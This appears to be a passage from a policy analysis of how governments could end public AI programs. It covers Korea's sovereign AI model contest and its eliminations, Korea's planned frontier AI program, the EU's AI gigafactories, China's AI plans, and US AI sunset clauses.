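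In the first evaluation, in January 2026, benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user feedback for 25. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud because it had adapted foreign models instead of training its own from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. It also dropped NC AI but did not disclose that team's scores.

The ministry had meant to drop only one team, so it opened an extra round to fill the empty place. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to return, and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, also declined to take part. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported worries in the industry that the contest was losing momentum. The startup Motif Technologies eventually took the place.

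Seven months later the ministry dropped Motif too. Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of several tests, against 37, 35 and 31 for its rivals, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). The ministry said the model was less usable and less widely applicable than the others. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart in the benchmark category, 2.4 in the expert category and 5 in the user category, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). A different team led each category, so fewer than 11.4 points out of 100 separated any two teams overall. Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores, but the other three teams went forward.

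These reviews let the government drop a team at little cost. The ministry estimated that computing for the third stage would cost about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team, based on renting chips for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). A team that fails the next evaluation is out of the contest, and the government avoids a commitment of several years.

But the contest must end with two winners, so it can't end with a finding that none of the teams is good enough. The ministry also discusses the criteria for the next evaluation with the teams it will judge. That may make the tests fairer, but it would be a poor way to look for a reason to end the program.

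### When the target moved

Dropping teams caused doubts about the Korean contest, but the rapid improvement of leading foreign models was a bigger threat. A Korean team could make real progress and still fall further behind the 95 percent target. In late September 2026 the ministry was reportedly reviewing the whole project, including whether to hold the final evaluation. It said it had not decided whether to terminate the project, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

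Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon soon promised that the contest would continue, with the two finalists now due in February 2027. The government also proposed a separate frontier AI program costing 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials feared losing the skills and companies the contest had built up. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, questioned whether the contest was still needed, since companies and agencies would probably prefer a successful frontier model.

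The timing suggests that Motif's elimination did not prompt the new program. Bae told lawmakers in October that planning had begun after the emergence of Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, in time for a May budget request. The ministry first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. It then switched to an open competition and an equity investment, partly to avoid favoring particular companies, according to 이 (2026), *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*.

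When its original goal became harder to reach, the government kept the old program and planned one many times larger. The contest's reviews were designed to choose between teams and included no set point for asking whether either program was worth having. Supporters can reasonably describe the government's decision as learning, and Bae argues that industry needs cheaper, specialized models as well as the most capable ones.

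The finalists could also make the contest harder to end. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the ministry was still deciding how to support them in 2027, and that it had to consider the benefits they expected and their trust in government policy (안 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). He also warned against letting those concerns distort government spending. Bae wants to move from deciding "whom to eliminate" to helping more developers grow (서 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). That may help Korean startups, but it would weaken the contest's most distinctive feature, elimination.

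The frontier program is the closest of the five to the proposed AGI project. Bae says South Korea needs it partly to prepare for superintelligence, but Ryu describes a more modest target, a model nearly as good as China's best open ones. The plan includes 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data, and companies would have to match the government's investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

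An equity stake would be harder to exit than a six-month chip rental, because closing the company would wipe out both public and private money. In October the ministry had still not decided whether to create a special company or how much of it the public would own. Bae was already telling lawmakers that failure could seriously affect the economy. On December 2 the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget that gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The published summary does not list the frontier program separately. The ministry could still put exit terms into the investment agreement before private investors sign it.

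### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's AI gigafactories are large data centers rather than a project to build one model. The EU and 18 member states plan to buy computing time in up to seven of them for companies, researchers and public agencies. EuroHPC, an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with member states, opened the competition for the gigafactories in July 2026.

EuroHPC itself has an end date. The EU created it in 2018 with a mandate to 2026, then replaced that law in 2021 with one that runs to the end of 2033. Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150 (2026) amended the 2021 law in January 2026 as part of preparing for the gigafactories. As with many American sunset clauses, lawmakers extended EuroHPC's life well before the first deadline and later gave it more to do.

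*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's gigafactory plan calls for more than €30 billion of investment, but only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reports that member states have pledged about €3 billion in total. The figures may differ because a pledge is weaker than a commitment. Nine countries pledged nothing. The Dutch government said it had no room in its budget and did not want to be locked into reserving a large amount of computing in advance from gigafactories that might never exist.

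Each smaller gigafactory can get EU money in two phases, up to €100 million in the first and up to €400 million in the second, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Tender slides on gov.pl, the Polish government's site, show that public money is paid only after EuroHPC has accepted the initial site, and again after it has accepted the expansion. Because 80 percent of the EU money is in the second phase, the expansion could be a useful point to stop, unless the first contract already obliges the EU to continue.

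The slides are not legally binding, and the cost of stopping will depend on the final contracts. In November EuroHPC extended the deadline for bids (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Under EU procurement rules, it can still cancel the competition without compensating bidders until it signs the contracts.

Acceptance of a gigafactory depends on the data center rather than on the models that customers later train there. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk or withdraw it from the European market, but the gigafactory used to train it could keep running.

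### China's plans

China's programs are the hardest to assess. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 goal was to make China the world's main center of AI innovation. The plan required ministries to hold yearly and midterm evaluations and to adjust projects as the technology changed. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 added a target of more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

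Neither plan is a single program with its own budget. Ministries, provinces, state banks and state-backed funds all pay for parts of the work. In January 2025, state investors set up an AI fund worth about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The published plans do not show what China spends in total or what it would owe if it stopped. There is even less evidence on secret military projects.

China's leaders could drop either plan without asking a legislature, so legal power is probably the easiest of the three tests for China to pass. It is less certain that a cancelled program would stay cancelled. After American complaints in 2018, officials largely stopped mentioning Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in advanced manufacturing, but they continued many of its policies. A rival would need better evidence than the disappearance of an AI program's name to judge whether China had ended it.

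### End dates already in US AI law

Congress has put sunset clauses on AI bodies before, mostly in its yearly defense authorization acts. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory group that was supposed to close in October 2020. Congress later extended it by a year, and it closed in October 2021. Its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, then founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, led by the commission's former executive director.

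The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies, is due to end in January 2031, ten years after Congress created it. The agencies would keep their own powers to do AI research, just as the national laboratories would if a president revoked the Genesis order.

The defense act for 2026 created a Pentagon steering committee on future AI, including AGI, and set it to end on December 31, 2027. All three end dates apply to bodies that advise or coordinate. Ending these bodies would not shut down a data center or stop a training run, so they have few of the defenders who make a large program hard to end.
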